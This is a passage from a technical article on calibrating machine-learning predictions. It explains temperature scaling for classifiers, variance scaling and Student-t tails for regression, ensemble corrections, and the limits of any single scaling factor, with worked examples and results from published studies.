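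Vector scaling overfitted much less. It could fit a different multiplier for every class, but the fitted multipliers were almost equal, so it was nearly the same as temperature scaling. This is good evidence that roughly one common factor could describe the networks' overconfidence, at least across classes. Guo and colleagues described miscalibration as "intrinsically low dimensional".

They also wrote that temperature scaling beat all the other methods on the image tasks, which overstates their results. It had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image combinations. In the other five it trailed by at most 0.6 percentage points, with the largest gap on Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 types of car. It did not have the lowest ECE on any of the text datasets, and on 20 News, a collection of news articles, it removed only about half of the error.

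Histogram binning had a lower ECE on Cars and 20 News, but it changed some predicted classes, which raised the test error from 14.3% to 16.2% on Cars and from 20.1% to 25.1% on 20 News. It also made the log loss worse than with no correction. On Reuters, another collection of news articles, temperature scaling raised the ECE slightly but lowered the log loss from 0.102 to 0.099. The network was already well calibrated there, and the test set had only 2,189 documents, so the rise in ECE may be due to chance.

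*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) later compared temperature scaling with a version of matrix scaling that penalizes its many parameters to avoid the overfitting that spoiled the method's original test. On the deep networks tested with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one temperature achieved between 94% and 99% of the richer method's reduction in log loss. For LeNet, it achieved only 29% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on CIFAR-100. Across 65 tabular datasets, with models that included decision-tree ensembles and small neural networks, it achieved about 70%.

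This pattern fits the inflated-logit explanation. A deep network that classifies its training data almost perfectly can keep increasing its logits, and a single temperature removes most of the resulting overconfidence. LeNet has much less capacity and is much less overconfident, so other kinds of error make up more of its remaining miscalibration.

### Entropy and the closest prediction

Mattei and Loureiro describe two mathematical properties that set temperature scaling apart from other corrections. The first concerns entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

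$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. Suppose a prediction $p$ is too certain and needs a particular higher entropy. Many distributions have that entropy. One way to choose among them is to take the distribution $q$ with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p$:

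$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The closest distribution with the required entropy is $p$ at some temperature, provided $p$ has a single top class and gives every class a nonzero probability. Mattei and Loureiro trace versions of this theorem back to at least 1978.

One example starts from probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 and requires an entropy of 0.9. The closest distribution with that entropy is roughly 0.12, 0.26 and 0.62, which corresponds to a temperature of about 2.7. Its divergence from the original is 0.34. Mixing the original with a uniform distribution can also reach that entropy, at about 0.16, 0.20 and 0.64, but the divergence is then 0.38.

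A tempered prediction can be close to the model's own prediction and still be far from the truth. If the model ranks the classes wrongly, tempering keeps the wrong ranking. The theorem also doesn't specify how much entropy a prediction should have. It covers only one input at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that a single temperature will give every input the right entropy.

Guo and colleagues proved a related result that does lead to a shared temperature. They considered every way of assigning probabilities to the calibration set that meets one condition, which is that the average logit of the correct class equals the average implied by the assigned probabilities. Of these, the assignment with the highest total entropy is temperature scaling with the same $T$ for every example. This $T$ also minimizes log loss, because the condition is equivalent to the loss having zero slope in $T$. The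 temperature is shared because the condition uses only one average from the labels, and whether one average is enough depends on the data.

### The only linear correction that keeps every prediction

The second property explains why the extra parameters in vector and matrix scaling can change the predicted class. Suppose a network gives dog a logit of 4 and cat a logit of 3, and vector scaling multiplies dog's logit by 0.5 and cat's by 1. The new logits are 2 and 3, so the prediction changes from dog to cat.

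Mattei and Loureiro prove that every linear correction except temperature scaling can change the top class. If a matrix $W$ and offsets $b$ preserve the top class, including ties, for every possible set of logits, they give the same probabilities as temperature scaling at some temperature.

The proof tests the correction on simple inputs. When all logits are zero, every class ties for first place, and the correction preserves the tie only if all the offsets are equal. The proof then uses inputs with a logit of 1 for a few classes and 0 for the rest to show that, within each column of the matrix, all entries off the diagonal must be equal, and the diagonal entry must exceed them by the same positive number $\beta$ in every column. The equal entries and equal offsets add the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output, so the correction has the same effect as multiplying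 the logits by $\beta$.

Temperature scaling preserves the predicted classes, but that doesn't make the probabilities accurate. A temperature of 50 also preserves every prediction, yet it would make almost any classifier badly underconfident. Preserving the prediction for all possible logits is also a stricter condition than most uses require. On real images, vector scaling changed the ResNet's error on CIFAR-100 only from 27.83% to 27.82%. Changing a prediction can even help. On Reuters, vector scaling lowered the error from 2.97% to 2.83%.

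A developer who wants a more flexible correction than a single temperature, without changing any predicted class, therefore needs a nonlinear one. Mattei and Loureiro present the theorem as an argument for both temperature scaling and nonlinear methods.

### Newer image networks

Guo and colleagues mostly tested convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, but by 2021 other designs had become competitive. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Two of the newer families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, were more accurate and better calibrated than the earlier networks, and they kept this advantage after temperature scaling. Most models were still slightly overconfident on ordinary test images.

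The amount of pretraining data made little difference to ECE after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, and their ECEs after scaling were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Within most model families, larger models had a somewhat higher ECE but were also more accurate.

One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident, and it was the only one trained with label smoothing, which replaces the training target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower value and spreads the rest over all the classes. In a separate experiment, Minderer and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of smoothing. Smoothing appeared to improve calibration, but once they fitted a temperature to each network, the one trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE. Label smoothing had lowered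 confidence, as a temperature does, but the amount wasn't fitted to the network's actual accuracy. Minderer and colleagues recommend training without smoothing and fitting a temperature afterwards.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that three later designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on ImageNet. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 9.4% to 1.6% for ConvNeXt, and from 3.8% to 2.1% for an older Vision Transformer. A single factor can therefore correct most of the error even when a network is underconfident rather than overconfident.

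Temperature scaling had little effect on the Swin Transformer, another older design. Two corrections more flexible than temperature scaling had a lower ECE on every network, so some of the remaining error was not due to scale. Hekler and colleagues also applied the corrections to artificially corrupted images. At the most severe level of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 3.4 percentage points. EVA's underconfidence on clean images had offset its drop in accuracy on corrupted ones, and temperature scaling removed this offset by making its predictions more confident.

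*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* shows the same danger on a smaller scale. It classified brain scans as healthy or as one of three kinds of tumour.

In this 2026 benchmark, the networks were trained with label smoothing, and the fitted temperatures were between 0.58 and 0.68. Scaling lowered the ECE in eight of nine training runs, in one case from 6.2% to 3.1%, but the log loss and the Brier score stayed the same or got slightly worse. The networks were right on 98–99% of the validation scans but less accurate on the harder test scans, so the temperatures sharpened the predictions too much.

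Networks trained with a controlled scale also support the idea of a common scale. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) limited the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a network's logits can change as its input changes. Dividing all logits by $T$ also divides this constant by $T$. Networks were underconfident when the limit was low and overconfident when it was high, much like a single network at different temperatures. But the two kinds of control are not interchangeable, because a limit during training also changes what the network learns, including how accurate it becomes. The best limit was about 32, whereas a network trained with a limit of 1 needed its logits multiplied by only about 1.85.

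### Why the success is still a puzzle

Even very simple models can need a more complicated correction than a temperature. Berta and colleagues work out the case of a logistic regression classifier whose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution within each of two classes. If the model's logit is $s$, the correct log-odds are

$$a s^2 + b s + c$$

Temperature scaling can match only the middle term, so it is exact only when $a$ and $c$ are both zero. This requires that the logits have the same variance in both classes and that the contributions of the class means and class frequencies to $c$ cancel.

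Suppose two classes are equally common and their logits have means of 2 and −2 and variances of 10 and 6. The model's confidence is 0.982 at a logit of either 4 or −4, but its prediction is right 92.7% of the time at 4 and 84.8% of the time at −4. Any temperature gives both predictions the same confidence, so none can calibrate both. At a temperature of 1.85, that confidence is 0.897, which is 3 percentage points too low at 4 and 5 too high at −4.

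Yet this imperfect correction removes 93% of the avoidable loss. Averaged over the two predictions, the log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by 0.124 before scaling and by 0.008 afterwards. For small errors, this excess is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so removing most of the error removes nearly all of the excess.

That helps explain why a formula of the wrong shape can do well, but only when a common factor accounts for most of the error. This is plausible for deep networks because their logits are inflated, although no one has proved that training must inflate them so evenly. Mattei and Loureiro call the question of why temperature scaling works so well "wide open".

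## Scaling the spread of a regression model

To recalibrate a regression model that predicts a Gaussian distribution, the developer multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one spread factor $s$ and leaves the predicted means unchanged. This factor is the equivalent of a classifier's temperature, but the developer can calculate it with a formula from the errors on the calibration set, whereas finding the best temperature takes a search.

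### The formula for the factor

Suppose calibration case $i$ has outcome $y_i$, predicted mean $\mu_i$ and predicted standard deviation $\sigma_i$. After scaling, the average log loss over $n$ cases is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi + \ln (s\,\sigma_i) + \frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{2s^2\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

The last terms average to the reduced chi-square divided by $2s^2$, so the loss simplifies to

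$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \ln s + \frac{\chi^2_{\text{red}}}{2s^2}$$

The slope is $1/s - \chi^2_{\text{red}}/s^3$, which is negative while $s^2$ is below the reduced chi-square and positive once it is above. The loss therefore has a single minimum, at

$$s^2 = \chi^2_{\text{red}}$$

To find $s$, the developer divides each error by its predicted standard deviation and takes the root mean square of the results. After scaling, the reduced chi-square on the calibration set is exactly 1. The actual log loss then equals the loss that the model's own probabilities imply, as it does at a classifier's best temperature.

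The method has several names. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, call it standard-deviation scaling. Their formula for the objective has a minus sign where the error term needs a plus, and gives $\ln s$ half its correct weight. As printed, it falls without limit as $s$ shrinks to zero. The factors they report are all above 1, so they evidently minimized the right quantity. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, print the correct formula and call the method sigma scaling. It is also called variance scaling, because multiplying the standard deviation by $s$ multiplies the variance by $s^2$. Anyone who copies a factor from one program to another should check whether it is $s$ or $s^2$.

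Here is an invented example with blood pressure predictions for four patients, in mmHg:

| Patient | Predicted standard deviation | Error | Error ÷ standard deviation | Squared | Scaled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 6 |
| B | 6 | −3 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 9 |
| C | 8 | −20 | −2.5 | 6.25 | 12 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 15 |

The squared ratios add up to 9 and average 2.25, so $s$ is 1.5. Scaling lowers the average log loss from 3.93 to 3.71.

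Patient C accounts for more than two thirds of the total. Without that patient, the average would be 0.92 and $s$ would be 0.96, so the fit would narrow the curves slightly instead of widening them by half. A single case has less influence in a larger calibration set. If the errors are Gaussian, the standard error of $s$ with $n$ cases is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$ of its value, which is 5% with 200 cases and 2% with 1,000. The estimate is less precise if very large errors are common.

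### How much log loss the factor can recover

By this formula, a single factor can lower the part of the loss that depends on $s$ from $\chi^2_{\text{red}}/2$ to, at best, $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \chi^2_{\text{red}} + \tfrac{1}{2}$.

Many models predict several numbers for each case, such as the temperature at every point on a map. A diagonal Gaussian gives each of the $d$ numbers its own mean and standard deviation and assumes that their errors are independent. The log loss of a case is then the sum of $d$ separate losses, and the reduced chi-square is an average over all $n \times d$ squared ratios. Subtracting the loss after scaling from the loss before gives the reduction per case:

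$$\frac{d}{2}\left(\chi^2_{\text{red}} - 1 - \ln \chi^2_{\text{red}}\right)$$

No single factor can do better on the same data. On a test set, a factor fitted on other data can at most match the value calculated from the test set's reduced chi-square.

| Reduced chi-square | Best factor | Largest reduction in log loss per predicted number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.097 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.002 |
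| 1.44 | 1.20 | 0.038 |
| 2.25 | 1.50 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.807 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 2.901 |

The reduction is tiny when the reduced chi-square is close to 1, because $\ln \chi^2_{\text{red}}$ and $\chi^2_{\text{red}} - 1$ then nearly cancel. The reduction is then about $\tfrac{d}{4}(\chi^2_{\text{red}} - 1)^2$, so halving the distance from 1 cuts the possible reduction to a quarter.

The ceiling is therefore a quick way to check whether scaling is worth trying. Suppose a model has a reduced chi-square of 1.1, and its log loss per predicted number is 0.3 worse than a rival's. The best scaling factor would close 0.002 of that gap. The rest must have other causes, such as less accurate means or spreads that are wide for the wrong cases.

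Small gains add up when a model predicts many numbers. For a map with 10,000 points and a reduced chi-square of 1.1, rescaling the spread can lower the total negative log-likelihood by about 23 nats. But a diagonal Gaussian treats the errors at different points as independent, when neighbouring errors tend to be similar, so this total can exaggerate how much the forecast has improved.

A reduced chi-square of exactly 1 means only that scaling every predicted spread by the same factor cannot lower the average log loss. For example, if it is 0.2 for half of the cases and 1.8 for the other half, the average is 1, but giving each half its own factor would lower the average log loss by 0.26.

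### Raising a density to a power

Scaling a Gaussian's spread is temperature scaling in a more general form. Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022), in *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification*, define temperature scaling for any predictive distribution with a density $p$. They raise the density to the power $1/T$ and rescale it so that it integrates to 1:

$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{1/T}$$

For a list of class probabilities, this is the same operation that developers use when they can see a classifier's probabilities but not its logits. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variances and the correlations between outputs, it gives

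$$p(y)^{1/T} \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2T}(y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)\right) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^\top (T\Sigma)^{-1}(y-\mu)\right)$$

The right-hand side is the formula for another Gaussian with the same mean but covariance $T\Sigma$. Every standard deviation is multiplied by $\sqrt{T}$, so a temperature of 4 doubles them all, and the correlations stay the same. The temperature is therefore $s^2$, and its best value is the reduced chi-square.

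With other distributions, tempering can change the mean as well as the width. A beta distribution describes a proportion between 0 and 1, and the one with parameters 2 and 8 has a mean of 0.2. Tempering at a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the density and rescales it, which gives parameters of 1.5 and 4.5 and moves the mean to 0.25. Widmann and colleagues avoid this by defining the density relative to $1/(x(1-x))$ instead of ordinary length. Tempering then divides both parameters by $T$, so at a temperature of 2 they become 1 and 4, and the mean stays at 0.2.

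### Detectors, medical scans and joint forces

Levi and colleagues tested the spread factor on an object detector, a network that draws boxes around things such as cars and people in photographs. They trained the detector on COCO, a large general collection of photographs, then froze it and trained an extra branch to predict a standard deviation for each box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. They fitted a factor for each of these four standard deviations on about 6,000 road scenes from another collection, KITTI, and tested the factors on about 1,500 more.

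To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions by standard deviation into bins of equal size. In each bin, they compared the root mean square error with the square root of the average predicted variance and expressed the gap as a percentage of the predicted figure. The normalized calibration error is the average of these gaps. They also tested isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can fit any rising curve to the predicted probabilities.

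| Box coordinate | Unscaled | One spread factor | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

The fitted factors were between 1.1 and 1.2. Before scaling, errors exceeded the predicted spread across its whole range and rose with it, a pattern that one factor can correct. For vertical position, the errors were 25.4% larger than predicted on average. A factor of 1.2 would reduce a uniform excess of that size to 4.5%, close to the 4.7% that remained after scaling. The more flexible method did slightly better on the two positions and worse on width and height.

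Networks trained on medical images needed much larger factors. Laves and colleagues trained three kinds of network on each of four tasks: estimating the share of tumour cells in breast tissue, a child's age from a hand scan, the position of a surgical instrument in video, and the position and angle of a needle. They ran each network many times with some of its units randomly switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. They then added the scatter of the answers, which indicates uncertainty about the network's weights, to the variance that the network predicted.

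Even with the scatter from dropout added, the spreads were too narrow in all twelve combinations of task and network, and the fitted factors ranged from 1.26 to 3.98. Without it, the factors ranged from 1.46 to 6.07, so dropout had supplied part of the missing spread.

Scaling reduced the average gap between squared error and predicted variance in nine of the twelve combinations, left it unchanged in two and increased it in one. The increase was on the breast tissue task, which had the smallest calibration set (600 images). Laves and colleagues also tried a small neural network as a more flexible correction. On the breast tissue task, it did worse than the single factor for all three kinds of network, probably because it overfitted. It did as well or better on the hand scans, which had 2,000 calibration images.

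Before scaling, the 90% intervals from one of the hand-scan networks contained only about 50% of the true ages. The network's fitted factor was 2.54. If its errors were Gaussian and 2.54 times as large as predicted throughout, those intervals would contain 48%. The close match suggests that the predicted curves had roughly the right shape but were too narrow by a common factor.

After scaling, the 99% intervals contained about 99% of the true values in every combination. Some intervals for lower probabilities became too wide, especially on the smaller datasets. Laves and colleagues suspect this happened because the calibration sets were too small or the errors were not Gaussian.

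*From Pixels to Newtons* (Lauer, 2026) uses a separate factor for each direction of a force. The model uses ordinary video of a person moving to predict the force inside a hip or knee joint along three axes. The training data came from 26 patients whose artificial joints contain sensors that measure the force directly. Lauer calibrated the predictions for each patient with factors calculated from the other patients' errors.

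The three factors were 1.87, 1.67 and 1.97, and they hardly changed when a different patient was left out. After scaling, 92.5%, 94.7% and 95.4% of the measured forces on the three axes fell within two standard deviations of the mean. The expected figure for a Gaussian is 95.4%.

The results differ between light and heavy loads, which these averages combine. When Lauer divided the recordings into thirds by peak force, the same range contained 97.7% of measurements in the lowest third, 98.4% in the middle third and 87.5% in the highest. If the errors in each third are Gaussian, the model's standard deviations would need to be about 12% smaller in the lowest third, 17% smaller in the middle third and 30% larger in the highest. Lauer notes that doctors usually care most about the peaks, where the model is still overconfident.

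### Spreads must already be proportional to errors

One factor can fully correct the predicted variances only if the typical size of the errors is proportional to the predicted standard deviation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\mu)^2 \mid \sigma\right] = s^2\sigma^2 \quad \text{for every } \sigma$$

Scaling can correct any error in the overall size of the predicted standard deviations, but only if their relative sizes are right. A case with twice the predicted standard deviation of another must have errors that are typically twice as large. On a graph of root mean square error against predicted standard deviation, the points then lie on a straight line through the origin with slope $s$, and scaling changes the slope to 1. Levi and colleagues' detector roughly met this condition. The spreads they drew at random in another experiment did not, and they were still badly calibrated after scaling.

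When the condition fails, the formula still returns a factor, but it is a compromise. In the earlier example with a reduced chi-square of 2.5, half of the standard deviations are 1 and should be 2, while the other half are correct at 10. The formula multiplies them all by 1.58, which leaves the first half still too narrow at 1.58 and makes the second half too wide at 15.8. The average log loss falls by 0.29, compared with 0.40 with separate factors, even though the predictions in the second half have become worse.

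*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which scaling left most of the calibration error in place. The paper studies pose estimation, in which a network locates points such as elbows and knees in a photograph. The YOLO26-Pose networks have a built-in estimate of each point's uncertainty. Scaling this estimate reduced the normalized calibration error only from 39% to 35% in the smallest version and from 39% to 32% in the large version.

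Klushyn and colleagues then froze the same networks and trained an additional output to predict the uncertainty. Before any scaling, this output had a normalized calibration error of 5% in the smallest version and 7% in the large one. The overall width of the built-in estimate was therefore only a small part of its problem. The new output was also much better at distinguishing points with large errors from points with small ones, which scaling every estimate by a common factor cannot improve.

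### Heavy tails

A predicted distribution can have the wrong shape even when its variance is right. Many real errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a Gaussian with the same variance. Because the reduced chi-square squares the errors, a few very large ones can raise the scaling factor for every prediction.

Suppose a model predicts a standard deviation of 1 for every case. This is correct for 95% of cases, but the other 5% have errors with a standard deviation of 5, and nothing in the input reveals which cases they are. The average squared error is 2.2, so $s$ is 1.48.

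| Interval | Share of outcomes inside, unscaled | Share of outcomes inside, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 66% |
| 99% | 96% | 98% |

The factor makes the 50% interval much too wide but leaves the 99% interval slightly too narrow. A smaller factor would improve the 50% interval but make the 99% interval even narrower.

The usual remedy is to replace the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution, which has a second parameter for the weight of its tails. For a single predicted number, the density is

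$$p(y) \propto \frac{1}{s\sigma}\left(1 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\nu s^2\sigma^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$$

A smaller $\nu$, called the degrees of freedom, makes the tails heavier, and the curve approaches a Gaussian as $\nu$ grows. With $\nu = 4$, an error of more than four standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 200, compared with about 1 in 16,000 for a Gaussian. The developer keeps the model's means and relative spreads and searches for the values of $s$ and $\nu$ that minimize log loss on the calibration set. For $\nu > 2$, the variance is $s^2\sigma^2\nu/(\nu-2)$, so the standard deviation is larger than $s\sigma$.

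Tempering a Student-t distribution differs from scaling its spread, because raising the density to the power $1/T$ changes the degrees of freedom from $\nu$ to $(\nu+1)/T - 1$. With $\nu = 5$ and $T = 2$, the degrees of freedom fall to 2 and the variance becomes infinite.

Klushyn and colleagues compared Gaussian scaling with this kind of tail scaling on photographs of people from COCO. They fitted separate parameters for each type of point, such as the left knee, on a fifth of the validation photographs and tested them on the rest. One of their measures, coverage error, uses regions that should contain 1%, 2% and so on up to 99% of the true positions. It is the average difference between the share a region should contain and the share it does contain. For the large version of another network, YOLO-NAS-Pose, the results were:

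| Correction | Coverage error | Normalized calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 15.4% | 5.47 |
| Gaussian scaling | 0.0602 | 8.1% | 5.42 |
| Student-t scaling | 0.0020 | 7.7% | 5.27 |

Gaussian scaling nearly halved the error in the predicted variances but more than doubled the coverage error. The Student-t fit almost eliminated the coverage error and lowered the log loss by 0.20, four times as much as Gaussian scaling did. It also had the lowest coverage error and log loss on the other three networks tested, though it slightly increased the normalized calibration error on one of them, the large YOLO26-Pose.

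Klushyn and colleagues attribute the heavy tails partly to the training loss. It levels off for very large errors, so a point far from its correct position has almost no influence on the weights, and training does little to correct it. Confusing a person's left and right legs produces errors of this kind. Knees and ankles remained among the worst calibrated points even though each type of point had its own fitted parameters.

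The same researchers, most of them at Airbus, also trained a network to find the corners of a runway from an approaching aircraft. Gaussian scaling kept coverage close to the intended level throughout. A runway has a fixed shape, and other objects rarely hide its corners, so gross mistakes are less common than with human limbs. The aircraft's navigation software also needs Gaussian uncertainties, so a Student-t distribution would have been awkward to use. In fog, however, the network failed on several frames, and its predicted spreads did not reliably widen when it failed.

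### A constant error that the spread misses

In weather ensembles, the error is often not proportional to the spread, and the mismatch follows a regular pattern. The spread reflects uncertainty about how the weather will develop, but some sources of error are present every day and affect all the forecasts alike. A temperature forecast for a grid square several kilometres wide, for example, misses local differences between a valley and a hillside. On a calm day the forecasts may agree closely and still all be wrong by a degree.

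Suppose this constant source has a standard deviation of 1 degree and is independent of the rest of the error, which the ensemble predicts correctly. On a calm day with a spread of 0.5, the total error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 + 1}$, or 1.12. On an unsettled day with a spread of 2, it is $\sqrt{4 + 1}$, or 2.24. The correct factor is therefore 2.24 on the calm day and 1.12 on the unsettled day. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the best single factor is 1.77. This gives standard deviations of 0.88 and 3.54, so the forecast is still too narrow on calm days and becomes much too wide on unsettled days.

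In 2005 Tilmann Gneiting, Adrian Raftery and colleagues proposed a correction called ensemble model output statistics, which adds the missing variance instead of multiplying the spread. If the ensemble's forecasts are $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and their variance is $S^2$, the corrected prediction is a Gaussian with

$$\text{mean} = a + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_Mx_M, \qquad \text{variance} = c + d\,S^2$$

Here $d$ is a fitted coefficient, not the number of outputs. In the example, $c = 1$ and $d = 1$ give the right variance on both kinds of day. Multiplying every spread by $s$ is the special case in which $c$ is zero and $d$ is $s^2$. When $d$ is zero, every day gets the same variance, which is the best choice if the ensemble's spread contains no information about the size of its errors.

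The formula for the mean removes constant bias and gives more weight to the better members of the ensemble. The spread factor can do neither, and it treats bias as uncertainty. In the earlier example, where the forecast had a correct spread of 2 degrees and a warm bias of 3 degrees, scaling would widen the spread by 80%.

Gneiting and colleagues fitted the coefficients by minimizing the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to continuous outcomes. A few extreme errors influence this fit less than they would under the Gaussian log loss, because the score for a distant outcome grows in proportion to the error, while the log loss grows with its square. They refitted the coefficients regularly on the most recent 40 days of forecasts. For sea-level air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, the corrected mean had a root mean square error 9% lower than the ensemble mean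 with an ordinary bias correction. The predictive distributions were also much better calibrated than the original ensemble.

Adding a constant variance helps only when the ensemble is most overconfident at small spreads, because a positive $c$ increases small spreads by a larger factor than large ones. Gallant and Wilson's river forecasts were most overconfident at high predicted flows. If their spread grows with the flow, as is likely, a positive $c$ would widen the low-flow predictions by a larger factor, even though the high-flow predictions need the larger increase.

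## What a single scalar leaves unchanged

Many properties of the predictions are the same at every positive value of the temperature $T$ or the spread factor $s$. A single scalar cannot remove an error in one of these properties, even with more calibration data.

### Fixed properties of a class prediction

Dividing the logits by $T$ divides the gap between any two of them by $T$. If the model gives classes $a$ and $b$ the probabilities $q(a)$ and $q(b)$, then after scaling

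$$\log\frac{q_T(a)}{q_T(b)} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}$$

Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds for every pair of classes by the same positive factor. The signs of the log-odds don't change, so the classes keep their order from most to least likely. The ratio between any two log-odds also stays the same.

A model can therefore rank the classes correctly and still give probabilities that no single temperature can correct. In the earlier example with logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the cat–dog gap is 2 and the dog–fox gap is 1. Suppose that photographs with this prediction show a cat 60% of the time, a dog 30% and a fox 10%. The correct gaps are then ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 and ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10. Correcting the first gap takes a temperature of 2.9, but the second takes 0.91.

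### Fixed properties of a regression prediction

After scaling, the predictive distribution for input $i$ is that of

$$\mu_i + s\,\sigma_i\, z$$

where $z$ is a standardised variable with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The factor $s$ has no effect on the mean $\mu_i$ or on the ratio of $\sigma_i$ between two inputs. The shape of $z$ is fixed too, so a skewed distribution remains equally skewed.

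A single scale factor also leaves correlations unchanged when a model predicts several numbers at once. Suppose a model predicts the rainfall in two valleys that feed one river. It gives each prediction a standard deviation of 1, which is correct, but it assumes a correlation of 0.2 between the errors when the true figure is 0.8. The predicted standard deviation of the total is 1.55 and should be 1.90. Multiplying the standard deviations by 1.22 would correct the total but make the prediction for each valley 22% too wide.

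### The exact condition for a match

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the condition under which a temperature can turn a model's distribution $q$ into the true distribution $p$. For some positive $\beta = 1/T$, $p$ must be proportional to $q^{\beta}$. In logarithms, for every class $k$ and input $x$,

$$\log p(k \mid x) = \beta \log q(k \mid x) + c(x)$$

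This makes $\log p$ an affine function of $\log q$. The slope $\beta$ must be the same for all inputs, but the intercept $c(x)$ can vary because it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calibration alone requires slightly less, because $p$ can then be the class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same prediction, instead of the true probabilities for each input.

Skobelev and colleagues illustrate a failure using an example with six possible outcomes. The model's probabilities fall steadily from the first outcome to the last, while the true distribution has a peak at each end. The middle row shows the model at temperature 1.49.

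| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Model at $T$ = 1.49 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Truth | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

At this temperature, two independent draws from the model agree 25% of the time, as do two draws from the true distribution, so the two distributions are equally varied by this common measure. Yet the model still gives the sixth outcome a probability of 4% instead of 30%. Fitting the temperature by log loss does not correct the prediction either. The loss falls from 2.49 at a temperature of 1 to 2.16 at 1.49, and keeps falling towards 1.79 as the temperature grows without limit and every outcome's probability approaches one sixth. The true distribution would have a loss of 1.52.

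*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that a temperature of about 1.9 made the continuations written by OLMo, an open language model, as varied as those in its training data, but their distribution still differed from that of the training data.

### Two groups that need different temperatures

With two classes, there is only one gap between logits, so some temperature can correct any single prediction that favours the right class. But different inputs can need different temperatures.

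Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions of two kinds, A and B, in equal numbers. Its confidence is 0.98 on every question in group A, and it is right on 85% of them. In group B its confidence is 0.90 and it is right on 90%, so it is already calibrated. Group A needs a temperature of 2.24, as in the earlier yes-or-no example, and group B needs 1. The single temperature that minimizes log loss across both groups is about 1.66.

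| Correction | Confidence, A | Confidence, B | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.465 | 6.5% |
| $T$ = 1.66 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.406 | 8.6% |
| Separate correction for each group | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.374 | 0% |

After scaling, the model is still overconfident by 6 percentage points in group A and is now underconfident by 11 in group B. The log loss falls because scaling reduces the large penalty for confident mistakes in group A. The ECE rises because it counts every percentage point of error equally.

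The model's confidence also remains higher in group A than in group B, although its answers in group B are more reliable. Someone who used only the more confident half of the answers would therefore pick the wrong half at any temperature. Even a much more flexible correction, if it kept the order of the two groups, could at best bring both confidences to about 0.875, the overall accuracy. That would reduce the log loss to 0.377, close to the minimum, but the confidences would no longer help anyone choose between the groups.

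### Ranking inputs by confidence

It is tempting to conclude that temperature scaling always keeps inputs in the same order of confidence. This is true with two classes, where confidence depends only on the size of the gap between the logits, and dividing every gap by $T$ keeps the gaps in order. It can fail with three or more. Here are two predictions from a three-class model:

| Prediction | Confidence at $T$ = 1 | Confidence at $T$ = 3 |
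|---|---|---|
| (0.515, 0.485, 0.000004) | 0.515 | 0.50 |
| (0.759, 0.1205, 0.1205) | 0.759 | 0.48 |

The second prediction starts out far more confident and ends up less confident. After scaling, the confidence of a prediction is

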